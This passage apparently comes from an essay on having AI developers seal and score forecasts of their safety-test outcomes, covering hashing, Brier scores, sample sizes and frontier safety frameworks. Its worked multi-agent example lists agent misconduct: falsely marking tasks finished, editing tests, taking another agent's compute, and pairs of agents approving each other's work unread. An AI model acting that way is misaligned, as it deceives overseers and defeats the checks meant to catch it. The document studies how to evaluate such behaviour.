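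*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues) compares five more elaborate protocols for healthcare decisions. One, Cooke's classical method, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. A developer could adopt this method once it has enough scores, but at first it would have little basis for weighting experts unequally.

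### Sealing the forecasts

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes how researchers in medicine and psychology register their hypotheses, experimental design and analysis in advance on a public website that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) propose questions that researchers who study language processing could answer in such a plan. They also argue for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers have any results. In a forecasting exercise, reviewers could catch vague rules for deciding whether a prediction came true in time to fix them.

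Machine-learning researchers have also experimented with preregistration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 that presented it as an alternative way to publish. But an ordinary preregistration would not be enough here, because if the developer registers the hypothesis that agents will falsely mark tasks as finished, readers can't tell whether it thought the chance was 55% or 95%.

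The developer can commit to its forecasts without revealing them by putting them in a file and publishing the file's hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from the contents. Changing even one digit in the file would give a different hash, so anyone who receives the file later can check that it is the original. The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise an outsider could calculate the hashes of all the likely forecasts and see which one matched.

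A hash doesn't stop a developer from sealing 50 files and opening only the five that look good. Magistrali and Shani kept their forecasts in their own project archive, which similarly leaves open whether such an archive also holds unreported forecasts. A public register that numbers every exercise, including the abandoned ones, would solve this problem.

### Running the test and keeping score

The developer also fixes the number of replicates in advance, because stopping as soon as something interesting happened would overstate how common such events are. Suppose the 20 replicates turn out as follows.

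| First confirmed violation | Combined forecast | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks an unfinished task as finished | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| Uses another agent's computing time | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Edits the tests | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Some other violation | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| No violation | 20% | 45% | 25% |

To calculate the Brier score, the developer treats each row as a separate yes-or-no question about each replicate. If the forecast for a row is p and the outcome occurs in a fraction f of the replicates, the average squared gap is

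f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The last term comes from differences between replicates, so no single forecast for all of them can remove it. It averages 0.140 over the five rows. The combined forecast scores 0.142, using the previous model's percentages as the forecast scores 0.152, and giving every outcome 20% scores 0.160. Subtracting the unavoidable 0.140 leaves the forecasters with an error of 0.002, compared with 0.012 for someone who assumed that nothing would change from the previous model.

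This is still weak evidence of skill. With 20 replicates, the 45% in the first row has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the two models might not differ in this respect. The developer would need about 100 replicates to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

The open question can also show whether anyone foresaw a specific behaviour. Suppose that in all three replicates with "some other violation", pairs of agents had agreed to approve each other's work without reading it, and that one of the 12 forecasters had predicted this in writing at the start. That prediction would be better evidence of whether the outcome was foreseeable than the experimenters' memories.

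The developer then publishes every question, including those it had to cancel, along with the individual forecasts and the results. The forecasts also make uneventful experiments more useful. The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* argues that a null result is more interesting when forecasts show that people expected an effect.

### How many experiments would it take?

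One exercise can't establish who forecasts well. Suppose a forecaster is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and we want to distinguish her from someone who guesses. We accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (in either direction) and want an 80% chance of detecting her skill. In the standard formula, these requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a single answer is 0.5 for a guesser and 0.49 for her, so the number of questions is

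n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)/(0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194.

With only 20 yes-or-no questions, an experimenter who is right 60% of the time would get 12 right on average, but someone guessing at random would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time.

Guessing is also a very low standard. If a simple rule such as "the new model will behave like the old one" is right 55% of the time, it takes about 770 questions to show that the experimenter beats it. Probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no answers, so comparing Brier scores may take fewer questions. How many fewer depends on how much the forecasts differ.

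These figures assume that questions are independent, but predictions about the same experiment tend to be right or wrong together. If each experiment supplies m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions per experiment and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 194 questions become about 720, which would require 72 experiments.

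The Social Science Prediction Platform has collected forecasts for more than 72 studies, but the studies come from many research teams. A single AI developer would need years to run 72 different multi-agent tests, and by then it would be testing very different models. Several developers could reach that number sooner by putting similar questions to a shared group of forecasters.

### What would the forecasts be good for?

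A complete record would let us estimate how often experiments end in a surprise, which collections of anecdotes can't do. Suppose we call an outcome a surprise if the combined forecast gave it less than a 10% chance. If 10 of 50 experiments ended in a surprise, the estimate would be imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%.

Even perfect forecasters would sometimes be surprised under this definition, because unlikely outcomes sometimes occur. The developer should therefore compare the number of surprises with the number expected from the forecasts. In the programming test, editing the tests was the only outcome with a forecast below 10%. Its forecast was 5%, so it was expected in 20 × 0.05 = 1 of the 20 replicates, and it occurred in one.

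Social scientists have produced such a record, so we know it is possible. Magistrali and Shani's sealed forecasts are a start for language-model agents, but they cover only one small model and one task.

It is less clear that people become better forecasters by seeing their scores. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, but that repeat forecasters in general were not. Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough, and the panel may have been better from the start. Selecting good forecasters has more support than training them. DellaVigna and Pope used measures such as effort and past accuracy to select nonexperts, who then outperformed the experts on new forecasts. An organiser could test the effect of feedback by giving it to a random half of the forecasters.

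AI forecasters seem to learn from such records. Wen's and Chen's teams trained models on earlier outcomes, and these did better than the same models without that training. A developer that keeps its questions and results in a consistent form could use them as training data, though it would need thousands of examples to match Wen's training set.

Forecasts might also help researchers decide which tests to run and when to stop. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers can look at the predictions before they begin a study. Behavioral Scientist suggests that if forecasters are very uncertain about something, it may be worth making sure the study measures it.

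Suppose a further test would cost a developer $20,000, and forecasters give a 2% chance that it will reveal a fault that would otherwise cost $5 million after release. The test is worth 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000, so the developer should run it. If the true chance is 0.2%, the test is worth only $10,000 and the developer should skip it. In 100 such tests, the developer would find two faults on average if the chance were 2%, and usually none if it were 0.2%, so it would take hundreds of tests to learn whether the forecasters' small probabilities can be trusted.

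There is little direct evidence that forecasts lead to better choices of this kind. Feldt and Moriarty found faults in their simulators because evolution was much faster or slower than they had expected, but these are only two anecdotes. The version of Claude that wrote down predictions before its experiments may have been more efficient, but the difference could have been due to chance. A proper trial would randomly select some planned tests for which the team sees forecasts before settling the design, then compare the number of faults found per dollar with and without forecasts.

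### Objections

Critics can reasonably object that nobody will list the outcome that matters. Anthropic had a related concern in 2024, when it changed its safety policy to stop relying on tests specified in advance, partly because these "may miss emerging risks". The "other" category can show whether forecasters are too confident in their lists, but not which unlisted outcomes a developer should look for. If forecasters give unlisted outcomes an average probability of 10% over 50 experiments, and such outcomes occur in 20 of them, they should raise that probability and the developer should spend more on open-ended exploration.

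Running the simulation may also be cheaper than forecasting it. If a replicate costs $15, the 20 replicates in the programming test cost $300, while an hour from each of 12 experts at $100 an hour costs $1,200. If the only goal is to learn what happens in that simulation, running it makes more sense. Forecasts are worth more when a run is expensive, as with training a frontier model, or when an experiment might be dangerous. Cheap simulations can then serve as practice questions to find out whose forecasts to trust, although skill at forecasting them may not carry over to expensive or dangerous experiments.

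AI systems could make predictions easier to collect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several frontier models to forecast catastrophic risks every week. Each model does its own research and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute notes that models can answer many questions without tiring, and that the best now approach the accuracy of top human forecasters on its benchmark of real-world events. The much poorer results on Freeciv are a reason to test the models separately on simulated populations.

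Companies might choose easy questions to look good. Comparing every score with a simple baseline, such as always predicting the usual rate, removes most of this advantage, because the baseline also scores well on easy questions. An outside body could also pick the questions at random from a full list of planned tests. Companies already accept random sampling of test results. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer's report on a model includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the developer can't show only flattering ones.

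Published forecasts may change what they predict. Contestants in Axelrod's second tournament had read about the first, and a developer that sees a worrying forecast may rewrite its prompts. The rewrite may be a good idea, but it creates a new experiment that needs new forecasts. If the aim is to measure accuracy, the people who run the test should not see the forecasts until it is over. A later language model may also train on the published questions and recognise the test, so the developer can delay publishing the exact prompts until it has stopped using them.

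Some questions are dangerous to publish, such as whether agents will find a particular route to a biological weapon, which may tell readers which route to try. In these cases the developer can publish only the hash and the final score, and let a few trusted reviewers check the full record. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) could serve as a model. It requires the company to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public risk report and to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, and some questions may be too dangerous to ask even in private.

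### Do safety frameworks require forecasts?

European rules come closest to requiring a recorded forecast. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an industry newsletter, counted 29 signatories in February, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Developers who follow the Code's safety chapter divide each serious risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain the assumptions behind it. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the document containing the estimate.

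An official could score these estimates when a model crosses a tier, although the Code doesn't provide for this. It does require developers to allow a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company can hardly do that without checking how its earlier assessments turned out. The Code also requires developers to describe, at a high level, how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies, but it doesn't require a forecast of any particular test result.

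OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, has no such requirement either. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from several risks, and sets in advance the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a new tier. These thresholds show what the company would do about a high score, but not how likely it thought one was. The first version of OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), listed forecasting among the company's processes for dealing with catastrophic risks.

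Anthropic has moved away from specific forecasts. Its original policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the effective computing power reached a dangerous level. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that by October 2024 it had relied on "rough predictions" in one area because its methods could not support confident ones. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. In the 2024 version, Anthropic asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test performance, but version 3.4, in force from July 2026, doesn't require recorded forecasts of test results.

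One of the thresholds in version 3.4 nevertheless depends on an expectation. Anthropic will consider AI research dramatically accelerated if, among other conditions, progress is twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the company doesn't write down that expected rate early, it will have to estimate it after seeing the actual rate, when hindsight bias could affect the estimate.

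Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an implicit forecast. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next full assessment, which is useful only if Google can predict roughly how much its models will improve in the meantime. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* offers more explicit wording that would have a developer forecast how much training computation its models would need to exceed the thresholds.

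Nearly all these provisions concern capabilities, which are already easier to forecast, and they would produce few scores. If ten developers each estimated one date for each of four risks, they would generate 40 forecasts. These forecasts would also tend to be wrong together, because faster progress than expected would affect every company at once.
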